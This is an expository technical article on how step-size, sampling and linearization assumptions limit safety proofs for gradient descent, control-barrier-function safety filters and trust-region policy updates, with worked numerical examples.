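# Step-size and linearization assumptions in safety proofs for learning systems

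## What a safety proof assumes about steps and slopes

A safety proof for a learning system is a mathematical argument that the system will stay within some limit if certain conditions hold. The limit may be a region that a robot must not leave, a maximum collision rate for a drone, or a requirement that training loss fall rather than diverge. Every such proof has hypotheses (the conditions), a conclusion (that the system stays within the limit), and a mathematical object that both describe, such as an equation of motion, an algorithm, or a piece of code. The deployed machine may differ from this object, in which case the conclusion applies to the machine only as far as the two agree.

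People who verify software have long written such conditions down. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them for a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved it correct down to the C code and, on some processors, down to the binary. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code and some 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the machine. It also matters which form of the program a proof covers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes security proofs that the language model Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code, which is closer than the source code to what a processor executes.

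Proofs about learning systems often analyse a smoother process than any computer can run. Some treat time as continuous and assume a controller reacts at every instant. Others treat training as continuous descent, or replace a curved function with a straight line near the current point. Real controllers and training programs take finite steps on curved functions. This difference matters for control barrier functions (conditions that keep a machine inside a safe set), trust-region methods (limits on how far one training update may change behaviour) and analyses that follow training along a continuous path. All three rely on a few pieces of calculus.

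### Steps, slopes and the error between them

Step size is how far a system moves between two updates. For a controller, it is the sampling period, say a hundredth of a second between sensor readings. For a training algorithm, it is usually the learning rate, the number that multiplies the slope to give the next move.

Euler's method is the simplest way to trace a curve from a rule for its slope. It starts at a known point, computes the slope there, follows a straight line with that slope for one step, and repeats. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own size reaches about 54.6 at time 4. Euler's method with steps of length 1 doubles the value four times and gives 16. Steps of 0.025 give 51.98, and steps of 0.0125 give 53.26, so halving the step roughly halves the error. The gap between the continuous path and the stepped one is called the discretization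 error.

Taylor's formula explains where the error comes from. For a function f with a second derivative, and a move of length d away from x,

f(x + d) = f(x) + f′(x)·d + ½·f″(c)·d²,

where c is some point between x and x + d. Linearization keeps the value and the slope and drops the last term, the remainder, which carries the curvature. Take f(x) = 5x² at x = 1, where the value is 5 and the slope 10. For a move of 0.1 the straight line predicts 6 and the true value is 6.05. For a move of 1 it predicts 15 and the truth is 20. The step is ten times as long and the error a hundred times as large.

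In that example the curvature is 10 everywhere. In general nobody knows c, so a proof needs a ceiling on the curvature over the whole region where the system might go. The ceiling usually enters as a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that a function's values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. The position of a car that never exceeds 30 metres per second has Lipschitz constant 30 as a function of time. The constant that matters most for training is the one for the gradient, the vector of slopes in all directions. If it exists, the function is "L-smooth", and Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, proves the standard consequence, the descent lemma:

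f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + y·∇f(x) + (L/2)‖y‖².

The right-hand side is the straight-line prediction plus the most that curvature can add. Now let y be a step of gradient descent, −η∇f(x), with learning rate η. The inequality becomes

f(new x) ≤ f(x) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(x)‖²,

and the bracket is positive exactly when η is below 2/L. A ceiling on curvature has turned into a ceiling on step size. Not every function has one: the curvature of x⁴ is 12x², which grows without limit, so no single learning rate is small enough for every starting point.

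### One example in full

Gradient flow is the path that gradient descent would follow with infinitely small steps. *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (Elkabetz and Cohen, 2021) bases its analysis on the fact that gradient descent is Euler's method applied to this flow.

Take the loss 5x² again, with x as the only parameter and its minimum at zero. The slope is 10x, so gradient flow obeys dx/dt = −10x, and its solution is x(t) = x(0)·e^(−10t). It shrinks towards zero from every starting point. Gradient descent instead computes

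new x = x − η·10x = (1 − 10η)·x,

and after k steps the parameter is (1 − 10η)^k times its starting value. It converges exactly when the factor 1 − 10η lies strictly between −1 and 1, that is, when η lies between 0 and 0.2. With curvature a in place of 10, the same algebra gives the threshold η = 2/a. Starting from x = 1:

| Learning rate η | Factor per step | x after 1 step | x after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
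| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.20 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1 | about 117 |

At 0.21 the loss climbs from 5 to about 69,000 in fifty steps, on a function where the continuous analysis promises convergence from anywhere.

In the row for 0.15, gradient descent converges but jumps across zero at every step, which the flow never does. Suppose that negative x is unsafe. The set of positive x is forward invariant under the flow, meaning that a path that starts in the set never leaves it, but gradient descent with a step size of 0.15 leaves it on the first step. The threshold for keeping x from turning negative is 0.1, half the threshold for convergence, so a step size that is small enough for one property can be too large for another.

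With many parameters, the second derivatives form a matrix called the Hessian, and its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, takes the place of *a*. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-parameter example with eigenvalues 20 and 1, so the threshold is 2/20 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, both directions converge. At 0.11, the shallow direction still converges but the steep one diverges, so the run as a whole diverges. The steepest direction sets the limit even if millions of others are nearly flat.

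### When the thing that moves is a policy

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, a safety proof is often about a policy, which is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy is usually a neural network. Distance between network weights is a poor measure of step size, because the same change in weights can alter behaviour a lot or hardly at all. Researchers often use the KL divergence instead. In one situation, it is the sum over actions of p·ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the old and new policies give each action.

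A driving policy might brake at a yellow light with probability 0.9 and drive on with probability 0.1. The divergence between the old and new policies is zero if an update changes nothing, about 0.04 if it lowers the braking probability to 0.8, and about 0.37 if it lowers it to 0.5. If the new policy always brakes, the divergence is infinite, because the old policy sometimes drove on and the new one never does. The divergence doesn't account for the consequences of actions, so an update with a small divergence can still include the one change that causes a crash.

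*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) studies an algorithm that improves a policy while keeping a safety measure V₁ at or below zero. V₁ can encode a cap on the probability of a collision during an episode. The paper's safety theorem assumes, among other things, that the gradient of V₁ has a Lipschitz constant L₁ and that every step is smaller than both 1/α and β/L₁, where α and β are settings of the algorithm. Each update must also use enough trial episodes, and the small optimization problem inside it must have a solution. If the first policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − Kδ no policy in the first K updates exceeds the limit by more than a certain margin, where δ is a failure probability that the user picks. The margin grows as the largest step approaches β/L₁. Checking the step-size condition is hard because L₁ depends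 on how the environment responds to actions, which the algorithm does not know.

### Three ways a guarantee can miss the system

An assumption of the proof may be false for the system, the bound may be too loose to rule anything out, or the code may only approximate the algorithm in the proof. These problems need different remedies, and one system can have all three.

The assumptions in these proofs often fail in deep learning. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024) write that for models used in practice one must drop both the Lipschitz condition on the gradient and the bound on the step size. Their smallest example is the two-parameter loss ½(1 − θ₁θ₂)², whose minima lie on the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1. The sharpness at a minimum is θ₁² + θ₂², which is at least 2 and has no upper limit along the curve, so the gradient has no global Lipschitz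 constant. Gradient descent can still converge to the flatter minima when the learning rate is below 1, but above 1 it converges from almost no starting point.

A bound can also be true but vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing that could have happened. For least-squares regression, *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) bounds the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow by a quantity that grows exponentially with training time. In a one-parameter problem with curvature 10, a start at distance 1 from the minimum, and a learning rate of 0.05, that bound is about 18 billion after fifty steps. The actual gap never exceeds 0.12, and it cannot exceed 1 because both paths stay between the start and the minimum. The bound is therefore vacuous from the fourth step on. Much of the looseness comes from the method of proof. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*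 (2026) bounds the same kind of gap by ½LηT for training time T, adding up an error of at most ½Lη² per step instead of compounding it. Applied to the one-parameter problem, that argument gives a bound of 6.25 after fifty steps, which is far smaller but still vacuous because it is above 1.

Similarly, in the theorem of Mestres and colleagues, a failure probability δ of 0.001 per update reduces the guaranteed probability to zero after a thousand updates. Choosing a smaller δ fixes this with relatively few extra episodes, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

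The third gap is between the algorithm on paper and the program that runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) examines tools that prove limits on a neural network's output. The tools bound the output in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network uses floating point, where rounding depends on the precision and order of the operations. The researchers built networks that detect and exploit such features of the deployment environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. In reinforcement learning, the approximation is often in the estimates. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, optimizes a clipped stand-in for the true objective, which biases its gradient estimates. Earlier safety proofs for the algorithm of Mestres and colleagues required unbiased estimates. Their new theorem allows biased ones but states a wider margin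 of possible violation. They then used PPO-style estimates to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they say that this implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

A system can violate the hypotheses of a safety proof and still be safe, because those hypotheses are normally sufficient but not necessary. If the example loss is changed to equal 5x² between −1 and 1 and to continue outside as straight lines of slope ±10, a learning rate of 0.21 is still too large for the curvature at the minimum, and gradient descent still fails to converge. But once |x| passes 1, each step moves x by 2.1 towards the other side, so a run that starts within 1.1 of zero stays within 1.1. If safety means |x| < 2, such a run is safe, but the standard proof cannot show it. Real networks can behave similarly. Cohen and colleagues found that training loss kept falling over long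 periods after the sharpness had passed 2/η.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

How much the gap matters in practice is partly an empirical question. Theorems and counterexamples establish what follows from a set of assumptions, but not which systems meet them. Simulation benchmarks count how often an algorithm exceeds its safety limit, though noisy estimates or a badly tuned penalty can cause this as easily as a long step. Researchers can investigate the cause more directly by logging the sharpness or the KL divergence at each update and comparing it with what the proof requires. These measurements cover only the networks and settings tested. Fine-tuning experiments on language models test whether safeguards survive further training, usually without a theorem guaranteeing that they will.

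Physical trials test the whole system, including delays and sensor noise that the proof may have left out, but they are few. Twenty flights without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 14%. The wording of the papers is a different kind of evidence, which shows whether readers learn of the gap at all. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* says in one sentence that its later results carry over to discrete steps if the step is small enough, and omits the details "for brevity".

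## Proofs that a controller stays inside a safe set

A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually comes without a proof of safety, but engineers can put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter is a small program that lets a command through if the command keeps the machine in a safe region, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. The proof then only has to cover the filter. Many of these filters use control barrier functions (CBFs). *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard theorem about them.

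### The theorem and its hypotheses

The theorem concerns control-affine systems, whose equation of motion has the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

The state x lists the quantities that change over time, such as positions and velocities, and u is the input. The function f describes how the system drifts when the input is zero, and g describes how the input affects its motion. Both must be locally Lipschitz. The designer defines the safe set with a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside.

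The oldest result used in these proofs is a theorem that Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s for systems without inputs. If the gradient of h is non-zero everywhere on the boundary, the set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point. Without the gradient condition, a system can satisfy this inequality and still leave the set. For example, if h = x³, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and a system that moves left at unit speed has dh/dt = −3x², which is zero at the boundary. Ames and colleagues point out that an earlier statement of the CBF theorem omitted the gradient condition, although its proof depends on it.

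Nagumo's condition applies only on the boundary, so it allows a system to race towards the edge and turn at the last instant. A CBF spreads the condition over the whole set. The function h is a CBF if at every state some available input satisfies

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left-hand side is dh/dt. With the common choice α(h) = ah, the value of h may fall, but never faster than a times its current size, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−at). On the boundary the right-hand side is zero and the inequality becomes Nagumo's.

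The theorem applies when h is a CBF with a non-zero gradient on the boundary. Any Lipschitz controller u = k(x) that satisfies the inequality at every state then makes the safe set forward invariant. The Lipschitz condition guarantees that the equation of motion has exactly one solution from each starting point. Ames and colleagues add that the set attracts nearby states, so the controller pushes the system back if noise or a modelling error moves it outside.

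### The filter, and the line that needs continuous updating

Because the inequality is linear in u, a filter can enforce it with a quadratic program, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

minimize ½‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The term b(x) = ∇h(x)g(x) measures how strongly the input affects h. If the policy's command meets the inequality, the filter passes it on. If the command falls short by s, and the input has no other limits, the solution is u_policy + s·bᵀ/‖b‖². The correction is in the direction that raises h fastest, and for a given s it is larger when ‖b‖ is smaller.

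A cart moves on a rail with a wall at x = 0, and its motor sets its velocity directly, so dx/dt = u. Let h = x and α(h) = 10h, and suppose the policy always outputs u = −1, which drives the cart toward the wall. This setup satisfies every hypothesis of the theorem, and the filter requires u ≥ −10x. The cart runs at full speed until x = 0.1. The filter then sets u = −10x, so x decays like e^(−10t) and never reaches zero.

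Now suppose the filter measures x once per period T and holds its output constant between measurements. Near the wall, the next position is (1 − 10T)x. This is the same recursion as gradient descent on the loss 5x², with T in place of the learning rate, so the largest T that keeps the cart from crossing zero is again 0.1. At T = 0.15, the cart moves from 0.1 to −0.05, which is past the wall.

The proof fails at the line

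dh/dt = ∇h(x(t))·(f(x(t)) + g(x(t))k(x(t))) ≥ −α(h(x(t))), for every t.

The controller in these proofs acts on the current state x(t). A digital controller acts on the last measurement, so it checks the inequality at an old state, while the proof requires it to hold at the current one. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, write that the guarantee "relies on the input being computed and applied continuously". The usual statement of the theorem includes no sampling period. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still gives the theorem in this form, where starting in the safe set implies safety for all t ≥ 0.

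*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (Tan, Daş and colleagues, 2024) derives the ordinary CBF inequality by linearizing a condition on the next sample, that h must not fall by more than γ(h) over one period. Replacing the next state with a single Euler step and h with its first-order Taylor expansion gives the CBF inequality with γ/T in place of α. The filter therefore drops a remainder of about ½T² times the second derivative of h along the path. For the cart this remainder is zero, because h is linear and the velocity is constant between samples, so the only requirement is 10T ≤ 1.

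### A state where the filter permits every input

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2025), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Incorrect Relative Degree Assumptions*, work out a case in which the remainder decides everything. Their system is a double integrator, where x₁ is a position, x₂ a velocity and the input u an acceleration. In its simplest version the safe set is the unit disc, h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², and

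dh/dt = −2x₂(x₁ + u).

At the state (−1, 0), the object is at rest at the left edge. There, h = 0 and dh/dt = 0 for every input, so the filter's inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0 and the filter allows every command, including u = −1, which accelerates the object outwards.

Suppose the controller holds u = −1 for 0.1 seconds. The velocity becomes −0.1 and the position −1.005, so h = 1 − 1.010025 − 0.01 = −0.020. With a period of 0.01 seconds, h is −0.0002. The second derivative of h at this state is −4, so the second-order term for a period T is ½·(−4)·T², which is −0.02 for T = 0.1. A period ten times shorter therefore makes the violation about a hundred times smaller, but no positive period makes it zero.

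The input then chatters, meaning that it switches rapidly. With α(h) = 2h and a policy that always outputs −1, the first five applied inputs at a sampling period of 0.1 are −1, 1.21, −1, 1.39 and −1, and the state is outside the disc at every sample after the first. Brunke and colleagues simulated a similar elliptical set with a single-barrier filter at 10,000 updates a second, and the input still chattered and the state left the set.

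The filter in this example violates the theorem's Lipschitz assumption as well as its continuous-time assumption. If the object is on the boundary next to (−1, 0), with a slightly negative velocity, the inequality requires an input of about +1 or more. The filter's output therefore jumps from −1 to about +1 between neighbouring states, which a Lipschitz function cannot do, so the theorem would not cover this filter even in continuous time.

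A smoother controller does not solve the problem. The rule u = −x₁ is Lipschitz and makes dh/dt exactly zero, so in continuous time the state circles the origin. This leaves no margin for discretization error, so even a tiny error accumulates. With a sample-and-hold period T, each step multiplies the distance from the origin by about √(1 + T²/2). At T = 0.1, the state spirals out of the disc and after 100 seconds is about twelve times as far from the origin as when it started.

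### Relative degree, and why bounded safe sets have such states

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the input appears. A position limit on the double integrator, h = 10 − x₁, has relative degree two everywhere because its first derivative, −x₂, does not contain the input. Engineers handle such constraints with high-order CBFs, which put conditions on further derivatives but still assume the same relative degree at every state. The disc has relative degree one except on the line x₂ = 0, where b(x) = −2x₂ is zero.

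Where b is zero, the input has no first-order effect on h and the filter is inactive. Where b is small, the filter can also be inactive in practice, if even the strongest input the motors can deliver would satisfy the inequality. An inactive filter is especially bad on the boundary of the disc, because the input there pushes the state along the tangent, and a straight move along the tangent of a convex set leads out of the set.

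Building on a result by Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, Brunke and colleagues argue that this is the normal situation for compact (closed and bounded) safe sets when the system's input matrix g is constant. Such a set has a farthest point in any direction in which the input cannot push. At that point the gradient of h lies along that direction, at right angles to every direction in which the input can push. In the disc, the input changes only the velocity, so the farthest points in the position direction, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), are where this happens.

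The argument requires at least one direction in which the input cannot push the system, but the published corollary omits this condition. A system with dx/dt = u and as many inputs as states has no such direction and none of the points in question. Most mechanical systems do have such a direction, because motors produce forces, which directly change velocities but not positions.

### Margins that cover the time between samples

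The most direct repair is to demand more at each sample than the theorem does. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, replace the inequality with

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + ν(T),

and look for the smallest margin ν that guarantees safety between samples as well. If the state never moves faster than Δ, it travels at most TΔ in one period. If the quantity dh/dt + α(h), for a constant input, has Lipschitz constant l, then it can change by at most l·T·Δ before the next sample, so a margin of that size is enough.

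An older formula bounds the distance travelled by an exponential in l·T. The best of the new formulas goes back to Taylor's remainder: it sets α(h) = γh/T, with γ at most 1, and needs a margin of only ½T times a bound on how strongly h can curve downwards along the path. Breeden and colleagues compared the formulas on a unicycle, a vehicle that drives forwards and turns, going round an obstacle of radius 10. Besides the margin, they computed the depth of the strip inside the safe set, measured in h, that the vehicle may become unable to enter:

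| Basis of the margin | Margin at T = 0.1 | Strip at T = 0.1 | Strip at T = 0.01 | Strip at T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant, exponential distance bound | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Lipschitz constant, speed times period | 570 | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Largest change over the reachable states | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second derivative of h | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

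The strips assume the best choice of α. All four margins are sufficient for the proof, but the first is useless at T = 0.1, because a vehicle with a top speed of 5 cannot raise h at a rate of 10⁵⁰. The margin of 570 implies a Lipschitz constant of about 1,140, and the exponential formula raises e to a tenth of that. In the simulations, the vehicle turned away from its target when it used either of the first two margins. With the second-derivative margin, it drove through a corridor 0.3 wide, which it did with none of the other methods. The strip for that margin also shrinks with the square of the period, while the strips for the second and third margins shrink in proportion to the period.

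The cart example shows the same difference. With a period of 0.05 and a top speed of 1, the second formula shifts the wall inwards by 0.05. The last formula does not shift the wall, because the second derivative of h is zero.

Adding a margin cannot fix the disc example. At (−1, 0) the derivative of h is zero for every input, so every input satisfies the original inequality, but none satisfies it once any positive margin is added. The existence theorem of Breeden and colleagues excludes such cases because it assumes that at every safe state some input satisfies the continuous-time condition with strict inequality.

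Singletary and colleagues avoid a Lipschitz margin by requiring the inequality at every state the system could reach within one sampling period. This also keeps the system safe between samples, but it requires computing with sets of states. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter may find no suitable input, and it then switches to a backup controller known to lead to a small safe region. They tested the method on a simulated Segway.

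Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, treat the outdated measurement as a disturbance. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L, its output is wrong by at most L times the distance that the state has moved since the last sample. A system is input-to-state safe if a bounded disturbance can push it only a bounded way out of the safe set. Their first theorem keeps the state in the enlarged set h ≥ −d, between samples too. For α(h) = ah, it requires

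T ≤ a·d/(L·λ·B),

where λ bounds the size of b(x) and B bounds the speed, both on the enlarged set. For the cart at T = 0.05, with a and L equal to 10 and λ and B equal to 1, this guarantees only x ≥ −0.05, although the sampled filter never lets the cart cross zero. A designer who cannot tolerate the excursion must start from a smaller safe set.

Their second theorem proves safety for the original set. It requires adding a multiple of bᵀ to the controller's output, which pushes the state inwards, and it requires b to stay away from zero on the whole boundary. The disc fails this second condition at two points. By the geometric argument above, every compact set defined by a single smooth h also fails it if g is constant and the system has fewer inputs than states. The theorem does apply to the paper's own example, a car that keeps its distance from the one ahead, because braking affects h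 directly whenever the car is moving. Bahati and colleagues leave the explicit bound on T out of their most general theorem because it involves constants that are "difficult to find in practice". As an alternative, they propose updating the input whenever the inequality is about to fail, which requires monitoring the state between updates.

### Conditions on the next sample

A discrete-time CBF compares h at one sample with h at the next, so it needs no derivative. If h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), with γ between 0 and 1, every sample is safe. The condition does not guarantee safety between samples. A vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second and sampled ten times a second covers half a metre between checks, so it could pass through a thin post while both samples are safe. The condition can also be non-convex in the input, which makes the optimization slower and less reliable, and it requires a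 formula for the next state, which nonlinear systems seldom have.

In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) use approximate formulas from the Runge–Kutta family, of which Euler's method is the simplest member. They prove what they call practical safety: for any tolerance R, all sufficiently short sampling periods keep the sampled states within distance R of the safe set. The proof shows that a short enough period exists but not how short it must be, so an engineer can use the result as a design method but not to calculate a safe period. The result also does not cover the time between samples. They accept this limitation because conditions that cover that time depend on parameters that are hard to estimate, and because they think violations at high sampling rates may be too small to detect. In simulations of single and double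 pendulums with periods from 0.01 to 0.5 seconds, the worst distance from the safe set shrank once the period was short enough.

Tan and colleagues restore protection between samples by adding a buffer δ to the discrete-time condition. Their zero-order CBF requires

h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ(h(now)) + δ, with δ ≥ (bound on the gradient of h) × (bound on the speed) × T.

If h is at least δ at the end of the period, it cannot have been negative earlier in that period, because it changes too slowly. The method needs two bounds but no Lipschitz constant for a derivative of h. It also handles constraints of high relative degree, because the input affects the next state.

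The buffer can still be too large for the system to meet. At (−1, 0) on the disc, with a period of 0.1, the best input is about 0.5 and raises h to 0.0025. If the inputs range from −2 to 2, the formula requires a buffer of about 0.45. Shortening the period T makes this mismatch worse, because the attainable increase in h falls with T² and the buffer falls only with T. The double-integrator simulation in the paper does not meet the stated condition either. It starts at speed 2 with a period of 0.1, which requires a δ of at least 0.2, but it uses 0.01. The simulated system stayed safe, but the theorem does not cover this case.

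### Several barriers at once

Brunke and colleagues handle the inactive states by replacing the single ellipse with the overlap of two larger ellipses, one shifted towards higher velocities and one towards lower. Each ellipse has its own inactive states, but no state in the overlap is inactive for both. The overlap is a lens with pointed ends, and at the points the two constraints together rule out the inputs that lead outside. With the paper's parameters, this shrinks the safe set to about 81% of the original ellipse's area.

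They then derive an upper bound on the sampling period, which requires Lipschitz constants for f, g and the filtered controller, a bound on b for each barrier and a bound on the speed. For short periods it is close to the bound of Bahati and colleagues, but the designer shrinks each ellipse by an amount dᵢ, and the guarantee covers the original ellipses, including between samples. At 10,000 updates a second, the required shrinkage was 0.0002 for one barrier and 0.0007 for the other, on a scale where h is 1 at the centre. No shrinkage was large enough for the single-barrier filter, because its chattering made the controller's Lipschitz constant too large.

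Few machines can solve a quadratic program 10,000 times a second, and the researchers' quadrotor ran its filter at 60 updates a second. When they repeated the simulation at 100 updates a second, the quadratic program had no solution under the tightened constraints. They removed the tightening and saw much the same behaviour as before. Two barriers are clearly better than one in these simulations, but at a realistic update rate the evidence for safety comes from the simulation rather than the theorem.

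### Learned barriers and neural policies

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is at most the product of the constants of its layers. If three layers each stretch distances up to tenfold, the bound is 1,000, but the true constant may be far smaller. The effect of a loose bound on a safety proof depends on which part of the system is the network.

If the policy is a network and the designer uses the bounds of Bahati or of Brunke and colleagues, the permitted sampling period is roughly inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the filtered controller, which increases with the steepness of the policy. The margins of Breeden and colleagues don't depend on the controller, because the input is constant between samples and any input that meets the stronger inequality is acceptable, however the policy computed it. This is a considerable advantage when the policy is unverified.

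A learned barrier is harder to handle. The derivative dh/dt contains the gradient of h, so a margin needs a Lipschitz constant for the gradient, which is a bound on curvature. Networks with the common ReLU activation are piecewise linear, and their gradient jumps where the linear pieces meet. The gradient therefore has no Lipschitz constant, and the network doesn't meet the theorem's requirement that h be continuously differentiable. Smooth activations remove this obstacle, but the bound can still be large. Even the hand-written barrier for the unicycle had a constant of about 1,140.

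Recent work mostly assumes these constants or estimates them. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) learns a barrier from recorded one-step transitions of a discrete-time system. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics, which need not be tight, and uses it to extend conclusions from the data to nearby states. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) covers the time between samples, but assumes Lipschitz constants for the barrier and for the terms that make up its derivative. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) builds the quadratic program into the network as a layer and infers forward invariance from the Lipschitz continuity of that layer's output. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives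 conditions under which such a program has a Lipschitz solution. The disc example shows that these conditions can fail for a very simple system.

When the dynamics are unknown too, the margin may not vanish even as the sampling period goes to zero. Niu, Zhang and Clark bound the dynamics using data and known Lipschitz constants, and keep the system safe between samples (*Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions*). Their margin includes the term 2·L_h·‖dx/dt‖, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, and this term does not depend on the period. Since dh/dt can never exceed L_h·‖dx/dt‖, a system on the boundary can meet the condition only if dx/dt = 0, at any sampling rate.

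*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tests a finished barrier at random states and uses Lipschitz constants of the barrier and the dynamics to extend the result to the states between them. The method works for neural barriers, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the state dimension. At ten points per dimension, a double integrator with two state variables needs a hundred points, and a drone model with twelve needs a trillion.

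## Proofs that a policy update stays within its safety limits

Constrained reinforcement learning puts the safety condition into training instead of into a filter. After each action the system receives a reward and a cost, for example 1 for every step it spends in an unsafe state. Training aims to maximize the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost of the policy π, J_C(π), at or below a limit d. In both totals, an amount received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The limit applies to the average over many runs, so with d = 1 a policy can spend every step of one run in a hundred in an unsafe state and still meet the limit, provided the other runs incur no cost.

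The training program must estimate the cost of a new policy π′ using only data from the current policy π. The proofs in this area bound the error of that estimate in terms of the size of the step from π to π′.

### From the old policy's data to the new policy's cost

Let V(s) be the expected future cost from state s under the old policy. The advantage A(s, a) is how much the expected cost exceeds V(s) when the system takes action a once in s and then follows the old policy. A negative advantage means that taking a first lowers the expected cost.

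The starting point is an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved by a cancellation. Take any run of the new policy and add up the terms γ^t·[cost(t) + γV(s(t+1)) − V(s(t))]. Every V except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is the run's total cost minus V at the starting state. The expected value of each bracket is an advantage, so

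J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · average of A(s, a), with states and actions from π′.

This is exact, but the average runs over the states that the new policy will visit, for which there are no data. The usual remedy is to take the states from the old policy and only the actions from the new one. This gives the surrogate, a prediction that can be computed from existing data. For a smoothly parameterized policy, the surrogate has the right value and slope at π, so it serves the same purpose as the first-order approximation in Taylor's formula.

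The error of the swap is at most the largest average advantage in any state, ε, times the distance between the two state distributions, again divided by 1 − γ. The distance between the state distributions is in turn limited by how much the policies differ in their actions. The measure here is the total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved that the states shift by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation over the old policy's states. Together these steps give

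J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + (predicted change) + 2γε/(1 − γ)² · (average total variation).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up costs over time, and the other arises because changing one action can change every later state.

Pinsker's inequality then bounds total variation by √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence. For the driving policy that lowers its braking probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the total variation is 0.1 and the bound is 0.14. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so if the average KL divergence is at most δ, the last term is at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)². An earlier paper, *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016), used the same two inequalities to bound how much performance a single update can lose.

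### Step sizes that guarantee improvement

To guarantee that reward improves, Kakade and Langford mix the old policy with a greedier one, which the system follows with probability α at each step. The predicted gain grows with α and the possible loss with α², so a small enough α always helps. Their formula for a safe α is (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R), where R is the largest reward per step and 𝔸 is the average advantage of the greedier policy. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the system follows the greedier policy on average once in 4,000 actions. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of this method yet keeps its per-step guarantee when a neural network or another approximation replaces exact values.

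Mixtures of policies are awkward to store and train. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to any pair of stochastic policies. The true return is at least the surrogate minus C times the largest KL divergence in any state, where C = 4γε/(1 − γ)² and ε is now the largest advantage of any single action. This penalized surrogate never exceeds the true return, and the two are equal at the current policy. A policy that maximizes the penalized surrogate therefore has a true return at least as high as the current policy's. The descent lemma for gradient descent uses the same argument.

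With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. An update that changes the policy by a KL divergence of 0.01 in some state would need an estimated gain of 396 to offset the penalty, although a reward of 1 per step adds up to at most 100 after discounting. Schulman and colleagues write that such penalties make the steps prohibitively small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and searches within a trust region, the set of policies whose divergence from the current one is at most δ. They used δ = 0.01 throughout.

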